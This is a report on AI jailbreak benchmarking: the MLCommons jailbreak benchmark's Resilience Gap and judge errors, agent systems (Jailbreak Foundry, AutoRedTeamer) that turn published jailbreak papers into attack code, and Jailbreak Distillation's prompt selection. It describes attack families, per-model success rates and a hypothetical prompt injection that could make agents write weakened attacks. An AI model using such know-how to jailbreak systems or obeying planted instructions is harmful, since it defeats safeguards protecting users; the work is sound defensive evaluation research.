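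The share of unsafe answers varied more by kind of attack than by hazard. It was 35.7% for role-play and templates, 32.8% for wrappers and schemas (which put a request into a structured format), and between 12.0% and 14.9% for four other categories. A benchmark with more role-play attacks would probably have found a larger gap in the same eight systems.

### Why the smaller gap doesn't show progress

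A reader who saw only the headline figures might conclude that jailbreaks had lost more than half their force in a year.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Text systems | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Seeds | 1,200 on 12 hazards | 264 on 11 hazards |
| Choice of attacks | Descriptive groups | Taxonomy by mechanism |
| Unsafe answers the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe answers the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
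| Unsafe answers to seeds | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe answers under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Resilience Gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

Maple and colleagues warn against that conclusion because the panel, seeds, attacks and judge all changed. Changing the panel of models alone can move the result by several points. With five models in each size class, MLCommons's original target, and the same class averages, the gap would have been about 10 points. With only the smaller models, it would have been about 21 points, close to the figure from version 0.5.

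The choice of seed prompts may instead have widened the gap. For version 1.0, MLCommons tried about 12,000 public prompts on twelve systems. It kept prompts that at least two systems had answered unsafely, and of these it preferred those that most systems had answered safely. This left many safe answers that a jailbreak could turn unsafe. MLCommons also dropped one hazard, specialized advice, where an answer passes if it includes a disclaimer. Someone using a jailbreak would presumably ignore the disclaimer.

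The grades aren't comparable between versions either. MLCommons grades a system from "Poor" to "Very Good" by dividing its rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference system. ("Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference system's rate.) Each version has its own reference system, so the same grade can correspond to different levels of safety.

To measure progress, MLCommons would have to run the old and new attacks on the same systems and use the same judge for all the answers. It would need to keep each old attack set working for at least one release after replacing it. The extra run would add to the cost but show how much of a change in results came from the systems and how much from the test.

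### New attacks need a new judge

Version 0.5 needed a new judge because MLCommons had built the existing one for ordinary safety tests, where most answers are safe. Some attack prompts were also too long for the existing judge's component models. Goel and colleagues tested five replacements. The one that missed the fewest unsafe answers (11.4%) also flagged 75.9% of the safe ones, while the one that flagged the fewest safe answers (1.3%) missed 84.8% of the unsafe ones. They chose a judge between these extremes.

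For version 1.0, MLCommons built a multi-stage judge. It checks for a refusal and decodes the answer if the jailbreak has put it into another format. It then gives the answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for legitimizing the harm and one for enabling it. For nine of the eleven hazards, a 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions for it fails. For privacy and sexual content, only the enabling score counts. MLCommons keeps the scoring guide separate from the rule that turns scores into verdicts, so it can change the threshold for a hazard without rewriting the guide.

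Even this judge lagged behind the attacks, because MLCommons added two of them after closing the set of human-labelled answers. The attack it had to leave out may be one of these two, so at least one and possibly both of them were among the eleven scored attacks without any labelled examples. Adding an attack late is easier than collecting the human judgments needed to check its results.

The labelled set contains 859 answers. Nine people independently labelled the first 40. They agreed well on the final verdict (reliability of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on the separate scores for legitimizing (0.54) and enabling (0.63). One person labelled the other 819. Measured against these labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

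In the version 0.7 paper, Maple and colleagues promised that the next benchmark would measure the judge's reliability separately for each attack family, because an overall figure can hide poor reliability on a particular family. The published results for version 1.0 give only overall figures.

### The judge's error rates don't fit the results

The two error rates can't both apply to the benchmark as a whole. Let *p* be the share of answers that are really unsafe. If the judge catches 83.6% of those and flags 37.9% of the safe ones, the total share it flags is:

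0.836*p* + 0.379(1 − *p*) = 0.379 + 0.457*p*

If no answers were unsafe (*p* = 0), the judge would still flag 37.9% of them. Yet it flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% on the seeds. Even the most successful attack category, at 35.7%, was below this supposed minimum. In version 0.5, the judge's rate on plain seeds was also too low, at 20.11% against a minimum of 29.7%.

Mistakes in the human labels can't explain the mismatch. The judge flagged 83.6% of the answers that people labelled unsafe and 37.9% of those they labelled safe. It therefore flagged at least 37.9% of all the labelled answers, whether or not the labels were right. In the benchmark, it flagged about half that share of the answers to jailbreak attacks. Either the labelled answers were a different kind from the benchmark's, or the judge worked differently on the two sets.

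A difference in the answers seems more likely. The labelled answers came from 15 seeds, ten attacks and twelve systems, whereas the benchmark used 264 seeds, eleven scored attacks and eight systems. Maple and colleagues found that the labels depended more on which system had produced an answer than on who labelled it. Plain refusals are usually easy to judge, so if the benchmark's systems refused more often, the judge had fewer difficult answers to assess. The labelled set may also have contained an unusual number of hard cases. It has fewer than half as many answers as the 1,800 possible combinations of its seeds, attacks and systems.

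The judge's true error rates in the benchmark are therefore unknown. But if it flags unsafe answers at least as often as safe ones, it wrongly flagged at most 18.65% of the safe answers under attack and 11.08% of the safe answers to seed prompts.

Errors within those limits could still distort the Resilience Gap. For example, the jailbreaks might have made no difference, with 5% of answers unsafe in both conditions. If the judge caught 83.6% of those unsafe answers but also wrongly flagged 7.3% of the safe answers to seeds and 15.2% of the safe answers to attack prompts, the results would match the published ones almost exactly.

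This is an extreme case, and other research gives good reason to think that jailbreaks work. But Maple and colleagues say that answers to attacks are harder to judge than answers to plain prompts, so some of the 7.57 points could well be judge error. Under attack, all eleven hazards had similar rates, between 14.78% and 22.66%, which would also fit this explanation if the judge reacted partly to an answer's strange form.

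Maple and colleagues argue that grading systems against a reference removes part of the error that all systems share. But false alarms that affect all systems equally still make the systems look more alike than they are. Suppose that 10% of a system's answers and 5% of the reference's answers are really unsafe. The system is twice as bad as the reference, which earns a "Fair". If the judge catches 83.6% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, it will report unsafe rates of 17.4% for the system and 13.7% for the reference. The ratio falls to about 1.3, and the system moves up to "Good".

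### What MLCommons keeps secret

MLCommons withholds the names of the attacks in the benchmark, the finished attack prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. It also withholds each system's results for individual hazards and attack categories, because it can't yet give them reliable margins of error.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) takes the opposite approach, collecting and publishing attack prompts so that other people can reproduce results and develop defences. This lets anyone check the benchmark but also use its jailbreaks, and public benchmarks tend to lose their value quickly.

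Keeping the attack prompts secret seems right. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a published jailbreak may keep working for as long as people use the model. Secrecy about the judge's errors is harder to defend. MLCommons could publish the judge's two error rates for each attack category without revealing any prompts, and those figures would help outsiders work out why the current rates don't fit the results. Approved auditors and researchers can see the full evidence, but Maple and colleagues mention only one review, a member organisation's check of the attack code.

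Secrecy also limits what a buyer can learn from the benchmark. A public agency that reads about a new jailbreak can't find out whether the benchmark includes it. The agency can see only which categories MLCommons says the benchmark covers, and an attack may behave quite differently from others in its category.

The seeds, however, come from a public practice set. A developer could train a system to refuse those requests when users make them plainly, which would improve its baseline. If the jailbroken versions still worked, its Resilience Gap would grow even though the system had become no easier to jailbreak. MLCommons plans to take future seeds from a hidden set.

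### Known attacks, one message at a time

MLCommons chooses jailbreaks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing its own, so even a perfect result would cover only known classes of attack. FAR.AI is a research organisation that tests how much effort it takes to break AI systems. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports finding no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across many harmful requests, for the two strongest models tested. It estimates that finding one in the same way would cost an attacker more than $14,000, compared with $58 at the low end of its range. FAR.AI similarly cautions that this doesn't certify the models as safe, because they were shown to resist only the attacks in the test.

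The benchmark also tests only single messages. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a May 2026 report from a company that sells security products, compares single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation on 15 models. In conversations, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 points against Nova Lite. A system's result on single messages is therefore a poor guide to how it will do in a longer exchange, and adding a leaf to the MLCommons taxonomy wouldn't change that.

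Maple and colleagues plan to address many of version 1.0's weaknesses in version 1.1. They want a larger set of human-labelled answers with a process for settling disagreements, a redesigned judge, hidden seeds and wider coverage of the taxonomy. They also plan to check before the next run that no system under test has helped to write the attacks.

The schedule may be harder to improve. Goel and colleagues expected version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but it appeared in October, at least six months late. Chu and colleagues found about eleven jailbreak papers a month in their collection. At that rate, researchers would have published more than 60 during the delay.

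## How Jailbreak Foundry and AutoRedTeamer turn published attacks into tests

Before a benchmark can use a newly published jailbreak, somebody has to turn the paper into working code. The paper may leave out settings that matter, and any released code probably runs only with the data and models used in the paper. Researchers first tried to reduce this work with toolkits that supply the parts every attack needs. More recently, they have used language models to write the code.

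### What a shared interface saves

PyRIT is Microsoft's toolkit for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. It began as a set of one-off scripts and grew into the six reusable components described in *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024). Datasets hold the seeds and prompt templates, and converters rewrite them, for example by translating a question or putting it into an image. Targets connect the toolkit to the systems under test, and scorers judge the answers. A memory component records every exchange, including each prompt as it was before conversion. Orchestrators combine these parts into a complete attack, which may be one message or a long conversation.

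If the library from the earlier example replaced its chatbot, its testers would only have to write a new target. The converters, the spoiler judge and the questions about endings would still work.

A shared interface saves more work as the toolkit grows. *TeleAI-Safety* covers 19 attacks and 14 models. If every attack needed its own code for every model, programmers would need to write up to 19 × 14 = 266 connections. With a shared interface, each attack and each model connects once, for a total of 33. Adding a twentieth attack takes one new connection instead of up to 14.

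A common interface also makes results easier to compare. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, put 13 attacks and 16 defences into one toolkit and tried them on Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safeguards, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One attack succeeded 92% of the time against the undefended model. A filter that screens out unnatural text lowered this only to 90%, while a classifier that screens prompts lowered it to 0%. (A classifier that blocked every prompt would also score 0%, so Zhang and colleagues measure refusals of harmless requests as well.)

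People still write the attacks in all three toolkits. Lopez Munoz and colleagues accept code from outside contributors, and a partnership with Stanford added two published attacks to PyRIT. Zhang and colleagues point out that rebuilding an attack takes a long time when its code isn't public, and that adapting released code can also take considerable effort. A shared interface reduces the work of adapting code, but someone still has to understand the attack.

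### Jailbreak Foundry's planner, coder and auditor

Jailbreak Foundry, which Fang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026, uses three language-model agents for most of that remaining work. The agents write each attack as a self-contained code module that plugs into a shared library, which handles common jobs such as sending messages to models, recording answers and counting costs.

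The planner reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and the authors' code if there is any. It writes a detailed plan that matches each step of the attack to a part of the library. The coder writes the module from that plan and fixes it until it runs without errors on at least one request. The auditor then compares the code with the plan line by line, without running it, and sends it back to the coder if anything is missing or different. After a set number of rounds, the module moves on even if the auditor still finds problems.

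Jailbreak Foundry next repeats an experiment from the original paper with the same seeds, model and settings, and the same judge where practical. If the attack's success rate is more than 10 percentage points below the published one, a different agent tries once to find and fix the fault. The attack can then enter the common test harness, a program that runs every attack on the same requests and uses the same judge for all the answers.

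Building a module took 28.2 minutes on average, and between 3 and 96 minutes in all cases. Chu and colleagues counted about eleven jailbreak papers per month, which the agents could turn into code in about five hours at that average speed. In a sample of 12 attacks, building a module used an average of 3.86 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), though 84% of these came from a cache, which makes them cheaper.

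The shared library also made the code shorter. For the 22 attacks with original code, the total fell 58%, from 22,714 lines to 9,549. Almost none of the reduction seems to come from the attacks themselves. Fang and colleagues examined the core logic of three attacks and found that one kept all 18 of its lines, while another went from 218 to 202. Most of the removed code was scaffolding that each research group had written for itself, such as evaluation scripts and data handling.

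The planner matters most, because the coder and the auditor have instructions not to read the paper. If the planner misunderstands an attack, the coder can copy the mistake and the auditor can approve it. When Fang and colleagues used another model, Kimi-K2.5, as the planner, the success rate of one complicated attack fell from 100% to 46%. Removing the planner lowered it only to 94%. They ran each variant once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a bad plan can apparently be worse than none. The comparison with the published success rate would reveal a shortfall this large, but not a misreading that left the rate about the same.

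### How close the copies are to the originals

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks from 26 papers. Ignoring direction, the copies' success rates differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Individual copies ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and six were off by more than 10 points. Because 14 copies were stronger than the originals, 14 were weaker and two were equal, most of the differences cancel out, and the copies' average success rate was only 0.26 points higher than the originals'.

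The repair step also raises the average, because it strengthens copies that are too weak and nothing corrects those that are too strong. Fang and colleagues report that it improved the six worst cases by 8.6 points on average, which adds about 1.7 points to the mean of all 30. Without it, the average copy would have been roughly 1.5 points weaker than the original. In the largest overshoot, the agents had made the attack more reliable, partly through better retries. A stronger copy may be useful to testers looking for weaknesses, but it is no longer the attack described in the paper.

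Half of the published success rates were above 90%, and 28 of the 30 came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both now old models. When nearly every attack works on a model, many versions of an attack will score well, so matching rates are weak evidence that the copy works the same way as the original. Fang and colleagues therefore checked four copies against the original code by hand. They found a few different default settings and some unused fallback code, but no changes to how the attacks work.

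The agents' copies of attacks work much better when the agents can consult the original code. On five attacks, the copies succeeded 86.3% of the time with that code and 66.5% when the agents had only the paper. Fang and colleagues chose these five partly because they had the largest gains over their published rates, so they aren't a random sample. Without the code, the success rate fell by 48.6 percentage points for an attack that works through a conversation and by about 5 for one that relies on a fixed template.

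Small omissions in a paper can greatly change the success rate an agent gets when it reproduces an attack. Suppose a paper describes an attack that keeps rewording a request until the model answers, but leaves out the limit on attempts, which the original code would show. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an agent that assumes five attempts will get a success rate of 41%, and one that assumes twenty will get 88%.

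Of the 30 copies, the eight that the agents built from text alone were on average 4.5 points weaker than the original attacks, while the 22 built with code were 2 points stronger. A weak copy makes the system under test look safer than it is, so such a benchmark may underestimate the danger of attacks whose code is private.

### How many attacks a test needs

Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models in the common harness, using AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o as the judge. Every attack succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so any one of them would have shown a tester that the model was easy to jailbreak.

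GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, was much harder to break. The average success rate was 9.13%, half of the attacks never succeeded, and only five reached 20%. But two of those five succeeded 82% and 51.1% of the time, so the model had severe weaknesses that most of the attacks didn't reveal.

Suppose a tester has the budget for five of the 30 attacks and chooses them at random. The chance of missing all five that reach 20% is:

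25/30 × 24/29 × 23/28 × 22/27 × 21/26 ≈ 37%

The chance of missing both of the severe weaknesses is higher still.

| Attacks in the suite | Misses all five attacks that reach 20% | Misses both severe weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 69% |
| 10 | 11% | 44% |
| 12 | 6% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 10% |

The third row shows the size of the suite MLCommons implemented for version 1.0. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on a total of 30 attacks, and Mia and colleagues counted 116.

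Fang and colleagues recommend testing defences with a small but diverse set of attacks. Such a set is good for estimating a model's general resistance, but it can be poor at finding isolated weaknesses. They sort attacks into five classes by the kind of disguise, such as a fictional setting or a code that the model has to decipher. Two of the classes contain 11 attacks each, and in each class one of the 11 exposed a severe weakness. A tester who picks one attack at random from every class has a 10/11 chance of missing each of these two attacks, and so an 83% chance of missing both. Choosing five attacks at random regardless of class would be more likely to find at least one of them. MLCommons divides attacks more finely, but it also aims for at least one attack per category, so it could have the same problem in crowded categories.

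Test suites also become outdated. One that stopped adding attacks at the end of 2024 could have included only 12 of the 30, and neither of the two that did best against GPT-OSS-120B. One of those two appeared in February 2025, about six months before the model's release, so a benchmark that adds attacks quickly could have had it ready in time.

The best attacks on one model can be useless on another. One attack succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and never on GPT-OSS-120B. On GPT-5.1, requests written in a formal structure, such as code or a database query, succeeded 65.2% of the time, compared with 26.0% for encoded requests. On GPT-OSS-120B, the formal requests succeeded only 2.1% of the time. A developer therefore can't safely reduce its test suite to the attacks that worked on an earlier model.

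### Attacks and harms that Jailbreak Foundry leaves out

The agents can add attacks to the shared library but can't change its basic structure, so an attack that needs something the library doesn't offer still takes manual engineering. For example, attacks that use a model's internal calculations would need a new kind of access, and attacks that use images would need image inputs and a judge that can assess them. Five of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry use multi-message conversations, which the MLCommons benchmark excludes.

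Another objection is that the modules can be too rigid. According to *AJAR* (2026), a design for attacks that adapt during a test, toolkits such as PyRIT mostly fix the order of an attack's steps in advance. An adaptive attacker may want to abandon a conversation, return to an earlier point and reword only part of it. If the module's code doesn't allow that, the test will miss what such an attacker could do with the same idea.

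Fang and colleagues included only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, which gave them a published figure to check each copy against. This left out attacks tested only on other data. The fidelity figures may not hold for those attacks, especially if they are harder to implement or depend on an unusual setting.

As in SAIF, adding an attack doesn't add a harm to the tests. People can connect other sets of requests and judges, but the planner, coder and auditor don't do this.

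Automation creates a security risk because the agents read papers and code by strangers, which could contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate them. These instructions could, for instance, make the agents write a weaker version of an attack so that vulnerable models pass the test. Fang and colleagues leave protection against such tampering to future versions.

### AutoRedTeamer and the search for new attacks

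Somebody has to choose the paper that Jailbreak Foundry starts with, but an earlier system, *AutoRedTeamer*, chose papers itself. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) released it that March and later published it at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. It was tested on models that are now well out of date, so its results are mainly useful for showing how the method works.

AutoRedTeamer's library began with four human-designed attacks. An agent searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for jailbreak research from the previous year. It scores each paper on how novel its method is, how much the method differs from attacks already in the library and how well it reportedly works. The agent then proposes attacks to build from the papers that score high enough. Some follow the published method, while others combine ideas from several papers.

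A language model then writes the code and tries the attack on part of HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. If the attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it. Attacks that pass go into the library.

During a test, another agent chooses which attacks to apply to each request, often several in sequence. It consults a memory of earlier attempts, which records how often each attack and combination worked and the resources it used. On GPT-4o, the full system succeeded on 69% of requests, compared with 43% without the memory and 12% when it picked attacks at random. Two attacks from the library did better on their own than random selection, at 37% and 39%, so a larger library is of little use without a good way to choose from it.

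The table compares AutoRedTeamer with AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier system that develops its own strategies, and with the best of six other methods. The figures in brackets show the average number of language model calls per request.

| System under test | AutoRedTeamer | AutoDAN-Turbo | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% (14) | 67% (8) | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 69% (16) | 76% (6) | 66% |
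| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% (9) | 96% (3) | 91% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 28% (12) | 2% (258) | 14% |

AutoRedTeamer's success rate was 7 points lower than AutoDAN-Turbo's on GPT-4o, and the two systems tied on Mixtral-8x7B. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless claim in their table caption that AutoRedTeamer had a higher success rate at a lower cost on all four models. Its clearest win was on Claude-3.5-Sonnet, the most resistant of the four.

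The claim that AutoRedTeamer needs fewer calls than AutoDAN-Turbo depends on the size of the test. AutoDAN-Turbo needed about 60,000 calls to develop its strategies, while adding attacks to AutoRedTeamer took 82. Including the calls to test the 240 requests in this experiment on GPT-4o, the totals are about 61,400 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 3,900 for AutoRedTeamer. But AutoDAN-Turbo uses fewer calls per request, so its total would be lower after roughly 6,000 requests.

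### How much the new attacks added

Zhou and colleagues also tested parts of the library separately on Llama-3.1-70B. The human-designed attacks alone had a success rate of 75%, the agent's additions alone 78%, and the full library 82%. Adding the agent's attacks to the human-designed ones therefore produced a useful but modest gain of 7 points, or about 17 of the 240 requests. The published figures aren't entirely consistent, however. The text accompanying the table gives 86% for the full library, and one of the original attacks has a success rate of 32%, 39% or 40% on the same model, depending on the table.

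Combining attacks seems to have mattered more than adding new ones. The best combination succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the stronger of its two parts, which is further evidence that combinations expose weaknesses that single attacks miss. Both parts were among the four attacks AutoRedTeamer started with, so this result didn't need the literature search.

AutoRedTeamer can also add new harms to its tests, which Jailbreak Foundry's agents can't. A tester gives it the name of a risk category, and it describes what the category includes, generates situations in which the harm could arise and writes its own seeds. Its usual judge receives this description along with each answer, whereas JailBound's judge receives only the answer. Zhou and colleagues tried the seed writing on 314 categories from an existing taxonomy of regulations and company policies. On Llama-3-8B, the resulting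 prompts succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench, a fixed, human-curated test set for the same categories.

The gap overstates how much better the generated prompts are. AutoRedTeamer revises prompts over many rounds and replaces those that keep failing with new ones modelled on the successes. The final set contains prompts that survived this selection, while the curated set includes every prompt, even those that don't work. A rate of 90% shows that the system can find many failures, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model fails. The harms also came from a list written by other people, so somebody had already foreseen them.

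### What a success threshold discards

An attack is ready in AutoRedTeamer if it succeeds at least 30% of the time, while Jailbreak Foundry checks whether its reproduction of the attack matches the paper. An attack that fails on a new model can therefore stay in Jailbreak Foundry as long as the reproduction is accurate.

A success threshold makes sense for a system designed to break a model in as few attempts as possible, but it has several drawbacks as a rule for building a benchmark. Which attacks pass depends heavily on the model used for the trial. On GPT-OSS-120B, a 30% threshold would have rejected at least 25 of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, including the one that succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1.

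The threshold also penalises attacks that work on only one type of hazard. If an attack always worked for privacy violations and never for the other ten hazards in the MLCommons benchmark, its average success rate would be 9%. The agent would revise the attack or leave it out, even though the attack had exposed a complete failure in one category.

Some attacks are weak alone but useful in combination. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the combinations their agent settled on included attacks with low individual success rates. One attack succeeded by itself 42% of the time on Llama-3.1-70B, where it was a common first step in longer sequences, but only 3% of the time on GPT-4o. If the agent had screened this attack on GPT-4o, it might never have added the attack to the library.

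Chance also affects whether an attack meets the threshold. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of the trial set, but if it had 20 requests, an attack with a true success rate of 31% would fall below the threshold about 38% of the time. One attack in their library has a measured success rate of 31%.

Attacks that no longer work are worth keeping. Six of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Running them again on its successor would show whether an update had brought back an old weakness, and Fang and colleagues plan regression tests of this kind. A sensible compromise would be to keep every faithful copy of an attack, running the strongest often and the rest before each major release.

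### Successors for agents

Several projects from 2026 extend the idea of a reusable attack library to agents that use tools. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) combines an attack library with adapters for different platforms, so testers can use the same procedures on agents from different companies. It also reports how many exchanges each assessment took, which shows how much effort the testing requires.

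Success is harder to define when the target is an agent rather than a chatbot. A chatbot's answer usually shows whether a jailbreak worked, but an agent may read a malicious document and act on it later. *GreyZone* (2026), which examines testing services for agents, argues that any comparison must state explicitly what counts as success and what evidence supports it. If one service counts an agent's promise to send a private file and another counts only a file that was sent, their attack success rates will measure different things.

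The projects also differ in what they save for later use. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) groups earlier systems this way. Some keep successful prompts, some keep strategies and memories, as AutoRedTeamer does, and others keep whole programs. All of these record what worked but not the conditions that made it work. *Agent Hacks Agents* instead keeps claims that later evidence can refute.

For the library's chatbot, AutoRedTeamer's memory might record that role-play produced spoilers in 12 of 20 attempts. A claim would be more specific, such as that the chatbot gives away endings whenever it speaks as a character who knows them. Testers could check this by having it play a character who doesn't know the ending. If the claim held up, the library would know what to fix. Otherwise, the testers would know that the 12 successes had another cause.

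### Public papers and public tools

Any tool that makes attacks easier to test also makes them easier to use. Lopez Munoz and colleagues present PyRIT's lower barrier to entry as an advantage because it lets security researchers try current methods on their own systems. Fang and colleagues warn that a lower barrier is a risk and call for responsible release practices.

For most of the 30 attacks, the added risk is probably small because the original code was already public. The risk is larger for the eight attacks that the agents built from text alone, and for the copies that were stronger than the originals. A table showing which attack works best on which model could also save an attacker much trial and error. Zhou and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities they found to the affected companies before publishing, but this gives less protection with open-weight models, which developers can't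 recall.

Fang and colleagues have made Jailbreak Foundry's code public. A body such as MLCommons could run a similar system in private and withhold the finished modules, as it already withholds its attack prompts. It would then be able to turn published attacks into tests quickly without publishing a new collection of working attacks.

Tests built from public papers lag behind new attacks and can miss those that are never published. The newest of the 30 attacks dates from December 2025, seven months before the ICML presentation. Agents can write the code in half an hour, so most of the delay comes from other steps, such as choosing the papers, checking the copies and publishing the results. A criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and a company that finds one in its own product may fix it without telling anyone. AutoRedTeamer's recombined attacks go a little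 beyond the literature, but they still start from ideas in it.

Developers can also use published attacks to train their models. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to extract ideas from a large collection of jailbreak research and used them to prepare an attacking model. The attacker initially succeeded 73% of the time against a model with existing defences. A defending model was then trained until the attacker's success rate fell to 7%. This is a real improvement against known methods, but if a benchmark takes its attacks from the papers that a developer used for training, a good score is weak evidence that the model will resist unpublished attacks.

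## How Jailbreak Distillation regenerates test prompts

Training a model on published attack methods can make it resist those methods, but training it on a benchmark's own prompts is easier and may achieve much less. Suppose the library publishes its forty attack prompts and a supplier teaches its chatbot to refuse them. The chatbot will pass the test, but it may still name the murderer when a reader words the question differently. Prompts published online can also enter training data by accident. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a public prompt set less useful over time even if nobody invents another jailbreak.

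A public judge has a similar weakness. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if developers had access to the judge from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark. A developer could build the judge into its product, block every answer the judge flags and get a perfect score. Unsafe answers that the judge misses would still reach users.

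### When scores stop separating systems

A benchmark also loses value when the best systems all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores can't reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the highest score anyone has reached. They measure this by comparing the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

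*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the difference

Saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The standard error is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. When the real gap is much smaller, the index is close to 1 and the benchmark is saturated.

By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used language model benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones showed it more often. The share is approximate because it depends on how the formula counts prompts. Suppose the best chatbot answers 96% of 400 prompts safely and the fifth best answers 90% safely. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if there were only √400 = 20 prompts, which gives an index of 0.57, or moderate saturation. With all 400 prompts, the index is almost zero. When they used the full number of prompts for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar (a rank correlation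 of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation level, out of five.

Keeping the test data private made little difference in their analysis, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. Saturation can also be a good sign, but if every chatbot refuses every prompt in a valid safety test, you can't tell from the scores alone whether they have all become safer or all trained on the test.

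### How BenchRisk rates longevity

McGregor and colleagues describe BenchRisk, a project that rates how well a benchmark's owners protect its users from false conclusions. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 precautions against them. It scores benchmarks on five dimensions, including longevity, which is how well a benchmark stays reliable over time.

Experts give each type of failure a severity between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. Each precaution reduces one or both by a set fraction. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which the experts treat as a 70% cut in likelihood. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points. The points for each dimension are then scaled to a range of 0 to 100.

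AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52. Of the other 24 benchmarks, four scored between 21 and 28, and 20 scored 11 or less, including six that scored zero. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk as finding that most public benchmarks have near-zero longevity, which fairly summarizes these scores.

However, the scores measure precautions rather than years of useful life. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models had improved on seven benchmarks, and concluded that the sample was far too small to support a conclusion. BenchRisk also isn't independent of MLCommons. Its list of failures began with problems found in MLCommons' own benchmarks, and at least four people co-wrote both the BenchRisk paper and the paper on the version 1.0 jailbreak benchmark. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the order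 in which they scored the benchmarks probably biases the results. Two effects favour early benchmarks such as AILuminate, and one disadvantages them. The low scores are easier to believe, because anyone can download most of the benchmarks that received them and train on them.

Even a private test becomes less reliable with use, because each score gives a developer a little information about what works on the hidden questions. Competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on the private ARC-AGI set over four years, and its creators suspect that entries are now overfitted to it. Secrecy, which MLCommons relies on, can slow this decline, but someone eventually has to replace the prompts.

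### From attacks to a fixed test

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make test prompts easy to replace. The researchers are from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University and are not the team that developed AISafetyLab. Their method, JBDistill, uses automated attacks to write many prompts and keeps the most useful ones as a static benchmark. When that benchmark gets old, testers run the process again.

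Zhang and colleagues start with 200 seed prompts from HarmBench. They build the test using four development models, which are not the systems it is meant to evaluate. These are small open-weight models from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 series, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Next, the testers run existing attack programs on every seed against each of the four development models. Four programs write single messages, and four others write conversations. All the resulting prompts go into a pool. They then try each prompt on all four models, and a judge records which models it defeats. A selection algorithm picks 500 prompts from the pool, and every system under test gets the same 500.

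This lets a static benchmark use prompts found by a dynamic search, which testers need to run only once. But the finished test can't adapt to a system that resists its prompts.

### Choosing prompts from the pool

Zhang and colleagues judge a benchmark by its effectiveness, separability and diversity. Effectiveness is the average attack success rate across the systems under test. Separability is the share of pairs of systems that the benchmark distinguishes, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates don't overlap.

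Diversity has two measures. Coverage is the share of the original seeds that appear in the benchmark. Versatility is the share of seeds with at least one prompt that defeats a given system, averaged over the systems.

To illustrate the selection step, suppose the library has three novels (A, B and C), four development chatbots (W, X, Y and Z) and a pool of seven prompts, from which it will select five.

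| Prompt | Chatbots that reveal the ending |
|---|---|
| A1 | W, X, Y, Z |
| A2 | W, X, Y |
| A3 | X, Y, Z |
| B1 | W, X, Y |
| B2 | W, X |
| B3 | Z |
| C1 | Y |

The simplest algorithm, RankBySuccess, selects the prompts that succeed against the most chatbots: A1, A2, A3, B1 and B2. They succeed in 15 of 20 attempts, but the resulting test has no prompts about novel C.

BestPerGoal goes through the novels in turn, first taking the best prompt for each (A1, B1 and C1). In the second round, it looks for prompts that defeat chatbots not yet defeated on that novel. For novel B, it takes B3, which works only on Z, over B2, which works on two chatbots that B1 has already defeated. For novel A, no remaining prompt defeats another chatbot, so it takes A2 or A3.

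CombinedSelection also begins with A1, B1 and C1, but fills the remaining places with the most successful prompts left, A2 and A3.

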